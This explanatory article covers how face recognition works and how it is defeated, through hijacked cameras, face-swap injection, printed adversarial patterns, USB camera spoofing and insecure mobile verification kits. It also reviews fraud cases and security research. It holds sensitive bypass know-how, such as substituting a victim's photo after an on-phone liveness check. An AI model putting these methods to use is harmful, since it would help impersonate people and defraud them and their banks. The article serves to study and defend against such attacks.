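# Defeating face recognition with hijacked cameras and with printed or worn objects

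## How face recognition reaches a decision and where it can be attacked

Face recognition is software that compares faces in images to confirm or discover who someone is. Phones use it in place of a passcode, banks use it to open accounts for customers they never meet, and police forces use it to look for wanted people in a crowd. Attackers have two broad options. They can change what the camera sees, with a photograph, a mask, make-up, a printed pair of glasses or light. Or they can bypass the camera and feed the software prepared video. Which of these might work against a given system depends on the steps between the picture and the decision.

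### From picture to score

In the mid-1960s Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues built a system in which people marked points on a photograph by hand and a computer compared 20 distances between those points, such as the width of the mouth. The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) dates the major change in the field to 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a deep neural network on at least 800 photos of each of 4,030 people. Over the next decade suppliers largely replaced their hand-designed measurements with networks of this kind.

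*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) follows a single frame from a street camera through a typical current system. The paper argues for abolishing the technology, but its account of the arithmetic is useful whether or not one agrees. The frame starts as about two million pixel values. A detector finds the face and five landmarks on it. The software then aligns the face by rotating, cropping and shrinking it until the landmarks sit in standard positions, which leaves a square of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in all. A neural network turns the square into 512 numbers, called the embedding. The software compares this embedding with a stored one to get a single similarity score.

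Everything later depends on the early steps. If the detector misses a face, the system has nothing to score. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense strategies*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of one well-known model, FaceNet, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors. The National Academies point out that hair and skin pores are no longer visible once the image is shrunk to this size. A forged face therefore doesn't need correct pores to match, and a printed pattern has to work through shapes coarse enough to survive the shrinking.

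Developers train the network on photos labeled by identity, adjusting it until embeddings of the same person lie close together and embeddings of different people lie far apart. They don't specify which features the network should use, so it may respond to things that no human would treat as part of a face. An adversarial pattern, which is computed to make a recognition model err, could exploit those responses. Errors of this kind also happen by accident. The National Academies list similar thick-framed eyeglasses among the causes of false matches, though recent algorithms make that mistake less often.

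For the comparison itself, many systems take the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *a* and *b*, as if each were an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system counts two embeddings as the same person when their score is above a set threshold. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of a match. Vendors choose their own scales (one runs from 0 to 19,000), so a threshold is only meaningful for the product it belongs to. A low score can come from a different person or from a bad photograph of the right one, and an attacker who wants to go unrecognised can exploit that ambiguity.

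### Verification and identification

Systems use the score in two ways. Verification checks a face against one claimed identity, as when a phone compares the person holding it with its owner. Identification searches for a face among many enrolled people, such as those on a police watchlist. *A Survey of Face Recognition* (2022) gives a rule for each. In verification, the system accepts image I as identity ID if the score s(I, ID) is above the threshold μ. In identification, it finds the enrolled identity with the highest score and returns it if that score is above μ, or "not recognised" otherwise. Product names don't reliably show which rule applies. The Traveler Verification Service at US airports, for example, does one-to-many identification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

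Criminal investigators often use face recognition without a threshold. The software returns a list of the most similar faces and a person picks from it, so someone who wants to stay hidden has to stay off the list or avoid being picked from it.

Choosing a match threshold means balancing missed matches against false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, measured both in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It ran the product on police video from London and Cardiff in which 401 recruits had each walked past the cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowd. With the threshold at 45 on the product's own scale, the system found recruits on the watchlist on 93.8% of their passes. It found them on 89.3% at a threshold of 55 and 83.1% at 63. To measure false alerts, the laboratory removed the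 recruits' pictures from the watchlist, leaving about 180,000 images of other people. The false alert rate was 1.20% at 45, 0.17% at 55 and zero at 63.

So at threshold 55, which some police deployments have used, the system missed about one pass in nine when nobody was trying to hide. To show that a disguise defeats a watchlist, a test has to find a higher miss rate than that. Police alert records can't show how often the system misses people. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live recognition alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct, but that count excludes listed people whom the system missed, because they set off no alert.

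The same miss inconveniences a phone's owner but helps a person on a watchlist. The owner is locked out for a moment, then tries again or types a PIN. Face ID, the face unlocking on Apple devices, allows five failed attempts before it requires a passcode, according to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*. This also limits how often an attacker can try. When a watchlist system misses someone, they walk on without being asked to look at the camera again, and the operator has no sign of the miss.

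### Dodging and impersonation

Dodging means that the system fails to recognise a person as themselves, and impersonation means that it recognises them as a particular other person. An attacker would naturally use impersonation to get into a phone or a bank account, and dodging to avoid being matched to a watchlist. One exception is someone who wants to claim benefits under two names, who has to dodge the search for duplicate faces when registering the second time.

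Take a made-up example in which the threshold is 0.40. A wearer of printed glasses who usually scores 0.70 against their own enrolled picture must lower the score below 0.40 to dodge, a drop of more than 0.30. A stranger who scores 0.05 against the victim's picture must raise it above 0.40 to impersonate them, a gain of more than 0.35.

Converted into angles, those distances are nearly identical, at about 21 degrees each, but the tasks are very different. The dodger can move the embedding in any direction that leads away from their own enrolled picture, while the impersonator has to move it towards one particular person. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have a cosine close to zero, rarely more than 0.1 on either side, so scrambling the embedding would be enough to dodge but would almost never match the wearer to a chosen victim. Real face embeddings don't spread out that evenly, but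 impersonation is still harder, and Kilany and Mahfouz likewise describe attacks with a specific target as more complicated.

Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, and lowering it does the reverse. If the operator in the example raises it to 0.60, the impersonator must increase their score by more than 0.55, but the dodger must lower theirs by only a little over 0.10.

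### In front of the lens and behind it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something meant to deceive the system, such as a photograph, a tablet screen, a mask or a pair of printed glasses. In an injection attack, the attacker puts images into the data path behind the lens, so the system never receives the camera's own picture. *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), a talk by the editor of the European specification for testing against such attacks, maps nine points where someone could interfere with a biometric system. Presentation and injection are the first two. At later points, an attacker might rewrite the score, replace the enrolled picture or override the decision, which is closer to an ordinary computer break-in.

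Carta separates the method of injection from the material injected. One common method is a virtual camera, software that an application treats as a physical camera. Another leaves the real camera running and replaces its images before they reach the rest of the system. The material can be a stolen recording, an altered one (such as a face swap) or a wholly synthetic face. A defender can use software to look for signs of a false camera without examining the face, or to examine the face without information about how the video arrived.

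Injection lets attackers avoid two problems with showing a deepfake on a screen in front of a real camera. The picture loses quality, and according to Carta, the best current checks easily detect the screen.

Adversarial patterns can enter on either side of the lens, but they take different forms. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the digital version as

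x_adv = x + δ

where x is the original image and δ is a small change spread over all of it. The physical version is

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where M marks a region of the image, say the frame of a pair of glasses, and p is the pattern that fills it. Outside the region the picture stays as it was. A faint change across every pixel is very hard to print and photograph, and a person in the street can't repaint the background behind them. The digital kind therefore needs a way into the data path, while the wearable kind has to do its work in a small area and can be as conspicuous as the wearer dares.

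### What a liveness check adds

Face recognition alone doesn't protect against a photograph, because a good photograph of the account holder is supposed to match the account holder. Remote identity checks, in which a customer sends a selfie and a picture of an identity document, therefore also include presentation attack detection (PAD). Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, describe three parts: one checks the document, one compares the selfie with the document's photo, and one performs PAD. A liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, is part of PAD and usually runs before the face comparison.

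Passive checks analyse the picture or video that the system already has for traces of a fake, such as the edge of a sheet of paper or the texture of a screen. Active checks present a challenge and look for the right response. The application may ask the user to blink or turn their head, or the phone's screen may flash a sequence of colours while the software checks that the light on the face changes to match. The National Academies call randomness the key to active checks, since an attacker who knows the challenge in advance can prepare the response. Extra sensors also help. Apple's Face ID compares depth information, which a flat print doesn't contain, and confirms that the user's eyes are open and directed at the device.

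Injected video is hard for these checks to catch. A genuine recording of the victim has no paper edge or screen texture. A random instruction should expose a recording, but *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who sit in front of a real camera and swap in the victim's face as they move, so the face blinks when the application asks. Injection attack detection (IAD) therefore also tests whether the stream came from a physical camera.

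### What the attacker knows and how testers count

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its gradients, which show how changing any pixel would alter the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the outputs. Commercial algorithms are mostly trade secrets, so attackers usually can't use white-box attacks on them. A black-box attacker can submit many trial images and observe the scores, or compute a pattern on another model and hope that it also works on the target, which is called transfer. There is some reason to expect transfer because many developers have built on the same published methods, but only testing can establish how much occurs.

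An attacker doesn't need any of this knowledge to show a camera a photograph or inject a face swap. These attacks require pictures of the victim, which are far easier to get than fingerprints.

Testers of attack detection report two error rates. APCER is the share of attacks that the system wrongly accepts as genuine, and BPCER is the share of genuine users that it wrongly rejects as attacks. Neither figure is much use alone, since a system that rejects everybody has an APCER of 0%. APCER is also not the chance that the whole attack succeeds, because the recogniser must still match the face. If a check accepts 10% of masks and the recogniser matches half of those, 5% of attempts succeed (again, illustrative numbers).

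BPCER can also vary greatly with conditions. Howard and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers with three models of phone and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive products, which the vendors had set to reject 1% of genuine users. In office light, seven of the nine stayed below 3% on every phone, but in low light only one did. Another product, which had rejected practically nobody in office light, rejected 66% of genuine users in low light on one of the phones. The test included no attacks, so it did not measure APCER. High rejection rates in low light put pressure on vendors whose customers sit in dim rooms to loosen the check, which lets in more genuine users but may also let in more attackers.

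### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about attacks comes from several kinds of source, and each shows different things. A court case can establish that a method worked against a running service and what it cost, but court cases cover only people who were caught, and nobody counts the failed attempts. A security test of a product can prove that a weakness existed on a certain date, though not that criminals were using it. Laboratory experiments give success rates under known conditions and can isolate the cause, but they usually involve willing subjects and often a model the researchers could inspect. Trials on commercial systems come closer to an attacker's position, but when an attack fails, the researchers may not learn whether the threshold, the liveness check or poor transfer stopped it. Certification laboratories follow a fixed plan and count every attempt, which makes products comparable,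 but a pass covers only the attacks the laboratory tried in the days it had.

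## Court cases and fraud statistics

Courts in China and the Netherlands have dealt with people who passed face checks in other people's names. All the cases below involve impersonation in verification. The public accounts vary widely in quality. Some are based on information from prosecutors or named court officials, others on a few lines from a news aggregator, and one on an AI-written summary.

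### False invoices in Shanghai

In January 2021, Shanghai prosecutors announced that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. In the case, a gang issued false value-added tax (VAT) invoices through shell companies. Chinese authorities use VAT invoices to track payments and catch tax evasion, so a false one is worth money to a business that wants to claim a purchase it never made.

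The fullest account of the method comes from 兰 (2021), *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, an article in the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph that draws on the prosecutors and a suspect's statement. Registering a company on the government platform required a face check, so the gang's specialist bought high-resolution portraits with matching identity details for 30 yuan each (under five US dollars). An app turned each portrait into video of the person nodding, shaking their head, blinking and opening their mouth. The specialist then went through the registration on an altered phone. When the platform tried to open the camera, the camera stayed off and the phone supplied the video instead.

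This was an injection attack using an animated photograph. The gang didn't need to break into a government server, because it controlled the phone and the platform accepted whatever the phone sent. The liveness check failed because it required gestures that the gang had already prepared. Choosing the gestures at random would have done little to stop someone who had a clip of each.

The gang also got past the face check on an app that businesses use to manage their electronic licences. The gang downloaded a company's licence and added a clerk's identity in the app, which let the invoice sellers use the licence as that clerk. So one successful face check presumably gave them continuing use of the company.

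The suspect also described a wider trade, with jobs priced at 25 to 300 yuan each on apps for government services, security, finance, payments and shopping. The cheapest jobs cost less than a bought identity, so the customer probably supplied the photograph for those. 兰 also found someone online asking 1,650 yuan for an altered phone. A manager at a security company told 兰 that some employees paid a hacker 30 yuan a month to fake their facial clock-in.

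The sum usually given for the case is 500 million yuan, or about 76 million US dollars. According to 兰, this is the total price and tax written on the invoices that several defendants issued. A business that wants a false invoice showing 100,000 yuan pays the issuer a fee, not the full amount. Yet AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, states that the two individuals "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million".

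That entry mistakes the face value of the invoices for takings and probably attributes them to the wrong people. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin, describes the face-check case as one that grew out of the invoice case, with the face specialists helping the invoice sellers and other customers. If so, the 500 million yuan is the invoice sellers' total. The South China Morning Post does mention takings of "millions of yuan", perhaps a hundredth of the face value, but the Xinhua article it cites has no such figure. None of these accounts gives a figure for the tax lost or the fees earned.

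袁 also explains that investigators uncovered the scheme by following the invoices, which led them to the face videos. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the platform had noticed anything wrong with the videos. The people involved were held criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information, an offence that covers the bought portraits and identity details and doesn't depend on how the face check works.

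### Payment accounts in Nanjing and Changsha

In October 2024, a court in Nanjing convicted a man whom Chinese reports identify only by his surname, Fu. He had illegally bought more than 1.95 million pieces of personal information, according to the AI Incident Database's *A man bought 1.95 million pieces of personal information* (2025), a translated Chinese news item. He used face-swap software to get into the payment accounts of 23 people. He changed the payment passwords and phone numbers of five of them, and used one person's account to buy two mobile phones for 15,996 yuan in total. The court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for infringing personal information and for credit card fraud. It also ordered him to pay 15,996 yuan in damages, delete the data and apologise in the national media.

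The drop from 1.95 million records to 23 accounts is not a success rate, because one person may have several records and reports of the case don't give the number of logins Fu attempted. According to prosecutors, he breached only one platform (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1163*). That suggests he tried others and failed. More detail about those attempts would be useful, because a platform he couldn't breach might have had a better liveness check or required something besides a face.

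OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud*, an AI-generated summary, describes Fu as "accessing 23 victims' accounts and stealing 15,996 yuan". Both figures are right, but all the money came through one account, so the loss is easy to overstate. These reports don't establish whether Fu injected the swapped face or showed it to a camera, or how the police found him.

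A university student in Changsha took more than 50,000 yuan over four months, more than three times as much, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*, which relays a Chinese state television report from August 2026. The student had bought a program that could generate face videos good enough to pass face recognition on one particular bank payment platform.

Despite that headline, the student needed names, identity numbers, phone numbers and payment authentication codes as well as a photo. To get victims' details, members of the group posed as customer service staff for video platforms or gaming companies and persuaded people to install remote-control apps. The student then used the codes and the generated faces to reset payment passwords. The court imposed one year and ten months in prison and a fine of 3,000 yuan, taking into account a confession and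 efforts to repay the victims.

Experts often recommend a second factor, such as a code sent to the phone, as protection against a forged face. This forces the attacker to do more, but in Changsha the attackers got past the second factor by deceiving the victims. A bank that later examined only the face video would miss this deception.

### A virtual camera in Hangzhou and 50,000 videos in Qingdao

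The clearest public description of a virtual camera in use comes from the Hangzhou case, which 马, 于 and 王 (2026) reported for China National Radio in November in *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！AI生成的“假人脸”真能通过人脸识别认证吗？*. Two people, surnamed Zhang and Wang, obtained phone numbers, profile pictures and identity details from a foreign social media app. They used face swapping to make fake liveness videos and fed them to a shopping platform through a virtual camera on a phone.

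The defendants logged in to other people's shopping accounts and sold the delivery addresses and shopping cart contents they found there, rather than emptying bank accounts. They also charged customers to pass real-name checks for them, which gives a customer an account that appears to belong to somebody else.

The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled at first instance that the two had infringed the personal information rights of a large, unspecified group of people and harmed the public interest. The court found them civilly liable, and the report doesn't mention a prison sentence, the number of victims, a financial loss or how the scheme came to light. Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant at the court, argued that individual losses are the wrong measure because people can't replace their faces and one forged video may lead to account takeover and theft. That is a fair reason to treat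 the breach as serious, even though the actual damage is unknown.

Zhang Xiaohan, a researcher at Fudan University, told the broadcaster that generated video could now handle checks that use nods, open mouths and coloured light from the screen. This is an expert's judgement, not a measured success rate. Zhang also said that apps can't guarantee their data are genuine on some cheaper phones or on phones whose owners have removed the built-in restrictions, and that a service with many logins may be unable to run its most elaborate checks on every one.

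In March 2026, police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made more than 50,000 moving face videos for false account registrations and scams, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, labels this summary as AI-generated, so the number needs confirmation from a police or court document. Even an exact count of videos wouldn't show how many false accounts were opened, because some videos may have failed and a customer may have needed several for one account. The summary mentions significant financial harm but gives no amount, and it doesn't explain how the police found the network.

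The Qingdao case fits a pattern of specialised suppliers. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes convictions in Guangzhou for selling personal information that buyers could use to make false face-check videos. The Shanghai specialist bought portraits from one party and served another. Because the work is divided, a conviction may remove one supplier and leave the rest in business, and two prosecutions may concern different parts of the same fraud.

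### The ABN AMRO accounts

Prosecutors in Amsterdam brought a case against a man whose own mistake exposed him. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) covered the hearing in March. ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, asks applicants for a photo ID and a selfie. Some of the identity documents in the case came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their ID for "verification" when asked. The man then used doctored images of his own face to pass the bank's check.

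One application combined a woman's ID with a selfie of a man. The bank investigated and found the other fraudulent applications. It isn't clear from the hearing report whether software or an employee spotted the mismatch. If it was the software, the face comparison caught a careless attack, while dozens of better-prepared applications got through.

The man told the court that he knew nothing about deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself at his computer for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over the computer remotely and produced the images. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. When asked how the original photographs had got onto the phone, he suggested they had come through links on a messaging service.

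The court convicted him on 17 June 2026. It sentenced him to thirty months in prison, six of them suspended, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), an aggregator's copy of a report by the public broadcaster NOS. The report gives the number of accounts as 47, one more than at the hearing. He must also pay the bank just over €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for €6,240.

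The compensation comes to about €280 per account, but it covers only what he owes the bank. Criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, among other things, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), which cites the newspaper De Stentor. In that kind of fraud, a caller claims to work for the victim's bank and persuades them to move their money. Those victims could have lost far more than €13,000, but the reports of the verdict don't give a total.

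The reports contain little technical detail. DutchNews.nl describes altered images of the man's own face, while De Stentor describes edited photographs of real people. Both descriptions are consistent with a face swap that put a victim's features onto his selfie. The reports don't establish whether he uploaded finished pictures, replaced the camera's output or held something up to the lens. The case is therefore good evidence that the bank's check failed, but it is little help in identifying which part failed.

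A second man may be involved in the ABN AMRO case. Police arrested a 38-year-old from Almere on 28 October 2026 on suspicion of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents and laundering money, among other offences. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that judges extended his detention by thirty days. The broadcaster doesn't name the bank, but it mentions a co-suspect who received two and a half years in June, which matches the ABN AMRO sentence. If the cases are linked, ABN AMRO went to the police in May 2025, after an internal inquiry found an account opened with a false ID. The man from Almere has not been convicted.

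Two years before the verdict, a member of the Dutch parliament asked about a news story in which hackers copied people's faces and stole from their bank accounts. The finance minister, Van Weyenberg (2024), replied in *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* that the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank. His reply covered only that incident and gave little reason to expect that Dutch banks would escape such fraud, and the man in Amsterdam opened his accounts the following year.

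### Adversarial patterns

The criminals in these cases used a likeness of the victim, either animated or swapped onto another face. None of the accounts mentions a criminal using an adversarial pattern. 兰's article does describe printed glasses with such a pattern, but researchers at a Chinese company used them in a demonstration. One of the company's product managers said at the time that attackers were mainly targeting liveness checks and that the threat from adversarial patterns was only beginning to emerge.

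Incident databases could give a different impression. AVID files the Shanghai case under "Adversarial Example", although its entry describes a hijacked camera, so a count of that category would include a crime committed with bought portraits. The error also matters for choosing defences, because training a recogniser to resist strange patterns would not have stopped a video showing the right face.

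Criminals had obvious reasons to prefer the portrait, which already matches the victim and cost 30 yuan in Shanghai with the identity details included. A pattern would be more useful to someone who has to appear in person before a camera or who wants to avoid recognition. People who avoid recognition would be hard to find in court records, since they may have committed no new offence.

### What a vendor's count measures

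Companies that sell face checks see far more attacks than any court. iProov (2026), a British supplier, states that its own threat intelligence showed injection attacks on iOS, the iPhone's operating system, growing by 740% in 2025, to 8.4 times as many. The company's post gives neither the starting number nor the number of checks in which it found the attacks, so the rise could be from 5 to 42 or from 50,000 to 420,000. The claim may be true, but the missing numbers matter more because the post promotes iProov's product as a defence against injection.

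Even a complete count of detections would not be a count of successful attacks. Roughly,

detections = (attempts × share detected) + false alarms

A successful attack is one of the attempts that the first term leaves out. Suppose that attackers make 10,000 attempts in each of two years, and that a vendor improves its software so that it detects 80% of them in the second year instead of 20%. Ignoring false alarms, detections rise from 2,000 to 8,000, an increase of 300%. Meanwhile the number of undetected attempts falls from 8,000 to 2,000. The vendor could truthfully announce a surge in a year when its customers had become much safer. (The opposite is possible as well: if attackers find a method that the software can't see, detections may fall while fraud rises.)

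When genuine users vastly outnumber attackers, false alarms can make up most of the recorded attacks. A service that runs ten million genuine checks and wrongly labels 0.1% of them as attacks will record 10,000 attacks even if there were none. The count would also rise if the vendor added customers or a detector for a platform it had not previously monitored closely. A new detector is especially likely to affect a figure for a single operating system.

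A rise in attempts also doesn't necessarily mean there are more attackers. iProov points out that criminals can automate injection and run thousands of attempts at once, so one persistent group could account for a large part of a year's growth. The company also warns that organisations may suffer systematic compromise without knowing it. This is probably right, and it is a reason not to measure the problem by detections, because a vendor's system cannot count compromises that nobody notices.

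A more informative figure would be detected attempts per 100,000 checks, for the same customers and with the same detection software in both years. To estimate how many attacks succeed, the vendor would also need its customers to report accounts that passed the check and later turned out to be fraudulent, though some would never be discovered. Without such data, the 740% increase is best read as a sign that one company is seeing more of these attacks. It doesn't show that 8.4 times as many succeed.

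### Official counts and the people who are not caught

Police and prosecutors publish numbers with clearer definitions, but their categories are broad. The Dutch police received nearly 70,000 reports in 2023 across eleven forms of online crime, with totals for each form ranging from a few hundred to tens of thousands, according to Politie's *Fenomeenbeeld online fraude*. The overall total indicates the scale of online fraud in the Netherlands, but it doesn't separate out cases in which a face check was defeated. Someone who loses money to a fake helpdesk caller has no way of knowing whether the receiving account was opened with a forged selfie.

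Between 2019 and the autumn of 2021, the Hongkou prosecutors' office in Shanghai accepted 50 cases of infringing personal information, involving 104 people, and prosecuted 80 people in 38 cases, 袁 reports. The office described defeating face recognition as a new type of this offence, alongside the ordinary buying and selling of personal data, but did not say how many of the cases were of this type.

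Searching court records by charge wouldn't show how many cases involved a face check. The Shanghai defendants were charged with infringing personal information, Fu with that and credit card fraud, and the man in Amsterdam with fraud, forgery and using stolen personal details. The Hangzhou ruling was civil. A researcher has to read the facts of each case to find the face check, and courts and prosecutors choose which cases to publicise.

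Court records also include only attackers who were caught. Invoices exposed the Shanghai scheme, and a selfie of someone of the wrong sex exposed the Dutch one. An attacker who avoids such mistakes, and whose accounts don't lead into another investigation, may never appear in a court file, so the missing attackers could be the more competent ones. The sums that courts tied to the attackers in Nanjing, Changsha and Amsterdam are modest. This might mean that defeating a face check seldom pays well, or that small operators are easier to convict, but it isn't possible to tell which from these cases.

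Cases also reach the public late. The Shanghai pair started in 2018, and prosecutors announced the case in 2021. The press covered Fu's October 2024 conviction in July 2025, and the verdict on the 2025 ABN AMRO accounts came in June 2026. By the time a case is public, a bank may have replaced its check and criminals may have changed their methods, so a conviction is better evidence of what worked at the time of the crime than of what works now.

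## Security tests of identity-checking apps and cameras

Security researchers attack products themselves, so they can describe more exactly how a false picture gets into the system, which reports of court cases often leave unclear. They have found weaknesses in deployed products that let false data in at the camera, on the line behind it, in the phone's software, in the app and on the link to the server. Most of the tests date from 2020 to 2023, and vendors have since repaired many of the flaws, so the results don't show which products are weak today.

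### A USB device in place of the camera

Windows Hello lets people unlock a Microsoft Windows computer with a PIN, a fingerprint or their face. Face sign-in requires a camera with two sensors, one for colour and one for infrared. In 2021, researchers at the security company CyberArk got past face sign-in with a custom-made USB device that the computer treated as such a camera. Tsarfati (2023) explains in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* that a USB device sends the computer a description of itself when plugged in, and the USB standard gives the computer no way to verify that description.

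The team found that Windows Hello used only the infrared pictures. When the device sent genuine infrared pictures of the computer's owner and colour pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob, the computer unlocked. A single infrared picture of the owner was enough to unlock it.

People don't usually post infrared pictures of themselves online, so the attacker would have to get one some other way. Tsarfati suggests walking past the victim with an infrared camera or placing one in a lift. Converting an ordinary photograph might also work, but Tsarfati expected this to be extremely difficult, and the team didn't show that it could be done. The attacker would also need physical access to the computer. The method is therefore better suited to targeting a particular journalist or executive than to large-scale fraud. CyberArk had no evidence that anyone had used it.

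CyberArk reported the flaw to Microsoft in March 2021, and Microsoft released a security update on 13 July. The update limited face sign-in to a list of trusted USB cameras, but CyberArk judged that an attacker could still imitate a camera on the list. Microsoft also pointed to a stricter sign-in mode that requires special hardware, drivers and firmware installed at the factory. CyberArk's preliminary tests suggested that this mode reduced the opportunities for attack, but only for people with compatible cameras. CyberArk recommended that computers confirm a camera's integrity before accepting its pictures, which is the idea behind device attestation.

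### Interference with the image signal

Inside a camera, a short data line carries the raw picture from the image sensor to a processor. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) disturbed the signal on this line with electromagnetic interference from outside the camera.

The sensor measures one colour at each pixel, in rows that alternate between blue-green and green-red. In the camera the team studied most closely, the receiving chip discarded any row that arrived damaged and put the next one in its place. After one lost row, the processor read green values as red or blue, which turned the rest of the picture purple. A second lost row restored the order. The researchers could therefore add a purple band and choose its position and width.

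The team produced such bands on eight cameras, including two dashboard cameras, a home security camera, an access-control terminal and a phone. To test the effect on face detection, they used three of the cameras to film 100 images on a monitor and ran the results through two face detectors. A single band changed the number of detected faces in 80.4% of attempts with one detector and 76.3% with the other. Usually the detector missed faces (64.7% and 62.1%), though it sometimes found faces that weren't there. The team didn't test whether software could identify anyone, although one of the detectors shares its name with the recognition model FaceNet.

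The interference counted as a success if it hid even one person, so these percentages are not the chance that a particular person disappears. In one example, it hid six people out of eight. A missed face gets no score, so the method might still help with dodging, but the study contains no evidence that it could help with impersonation.

The attacker also has to get very close. The paper reports a range of up to 30 cm using a directional antenna. In the main comparison of the eight cameras, the maximum distance ranged from 15 to 82 mm. It was 15 mm for the access-control terminal and 18 mm for the phone. Someone that close to a surveillance camera could cover the lens instead, although an operator might be more likely to think a fault had caused a purple stripe. Jiang and colleagues recommend shielding the line, handling damaged rows better and using software to look for the colour change.

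### The phone's software

A remote face check runs on the customer's own phone, and the customer may be the attacker. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023) studied this risk in apps that take a picture or video on the phone and send it to a server for comparison. Their tool, XFVSChecker, searched 43,422 Android apps downloaded in May 2021 and found 2,213 with this kind of check. All but 78 of these came from the app store of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi.

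About 95% of the 2,213 apps used at least one of 14 leading face-recognition kits. These are ready-made components that specialist companies supply for developers to build into their apps, so one flawed kit can affect hundreds of apps. The researchers analysed more than 80 apps, covering 12 of the kits, and every one was vulnerable to at least one of four attacks. They did not test the other 2,100 or so, many of which contained the same kits.

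One of the four attacks was camera hijacking, the method used in the Shanghai case. The team studied 12 apps in detail, one for each kit, and judged all of them vulnerable to it if the attacker could make a good enough video. Most used Android's standard camera functions, which an altered phone can intercept. The apps did check for signs of tampering, but a modified version of Android got past all of these checks.

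Some liveness checks required better video than others. One cryptocurrency wallet asked users for pictures taken at different distances. The researchers imitated the changes in distance by enlarging and shrinking a still photograph.

A strong check on the server might have caught more of these videos. *Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of how well cloud companies' liveness services withstood deepfakes. According to Zhang and colleagues, it showed that most servers did not check for deepfakes.

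### The app and its face-recognition kit

The other three attacks didn't require a deepfake and relied on the way apps divided the work between phone and server. Many apps ran the main liveness check on the phone and the face comparison on the server. An attacker could pass the liveness check with their own face, then replace the picture with the victim's photograph before it reached the server. Eight of the 12 apps were vulnerable to this substitution. In four, the attacker could make the liveness check easier by changing the settings that the server sent to the phone. In one, a financial app with no liveness check on its server, the attacker could skip the check altogether. Most of these attacks required only one photo of the victim and an account identifier such as a phone number.

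Wang, Luo and Lau (2023), working independently at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, came to similar conclusions in *The Living Dead*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference. They examined 18 Android face-recognition kits and found insecure design or implementation in 11. They assumed that the attacker had complete control of their own phone and a photo of the victim.

Several of the kits had no reliable way to link the result of the liveness check to the picture sent with it. In some, the phone encrypted the result but left the picture unprotected, so an attacker could change only the picture. Others let an attacker edit the list of required gestures, and sometimes accepted an empty list.

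Some defences were useless because they were designed to stop a different kind of attack. Kits that checked for a simulated phone did not work against an attacker using a real one. Some services ran a second check on the server for signs that someone had photographed a print, but the attacker uploaded the original image file, which had none.

The companies had practical reasons for this design. Wang and colleagues point out that a phone can send one to three pictures much more easily than about a hundred frames of video, especially over a poor mobile connection. Users also get annoyed when one missed nod means repeating the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues add that checking every video on the server is expensive and raises privacy concerns. The Hong Kong team blamed both the kit suppliers, who left insecure options available, and the developers who used them. For example, a library meant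 to help financial apps connect securely to a banking service itself used a face-recognition kit insecurely.

The team then looked for the kits in 18,096 apps from one app market. *Living a Lie* (2024), the follow-up paper, reports that 802 of them contained a kit the team recognised and that those apps had more than 100 million downloads in total. It puts the affected share at about 40%, or roughly 320 apps, which agrees with OpenGov Asia's (2023) figure of about 300. This is a count of apps that contained a vulnerable kit, and the researchers can't have broken into each one. Some apps may have had extra protection on the server, and others may not have used the kit to check identity. Zhang and colleagues removed 60 apps from their own count because those apps used face software for purposes such as beautifying photos.

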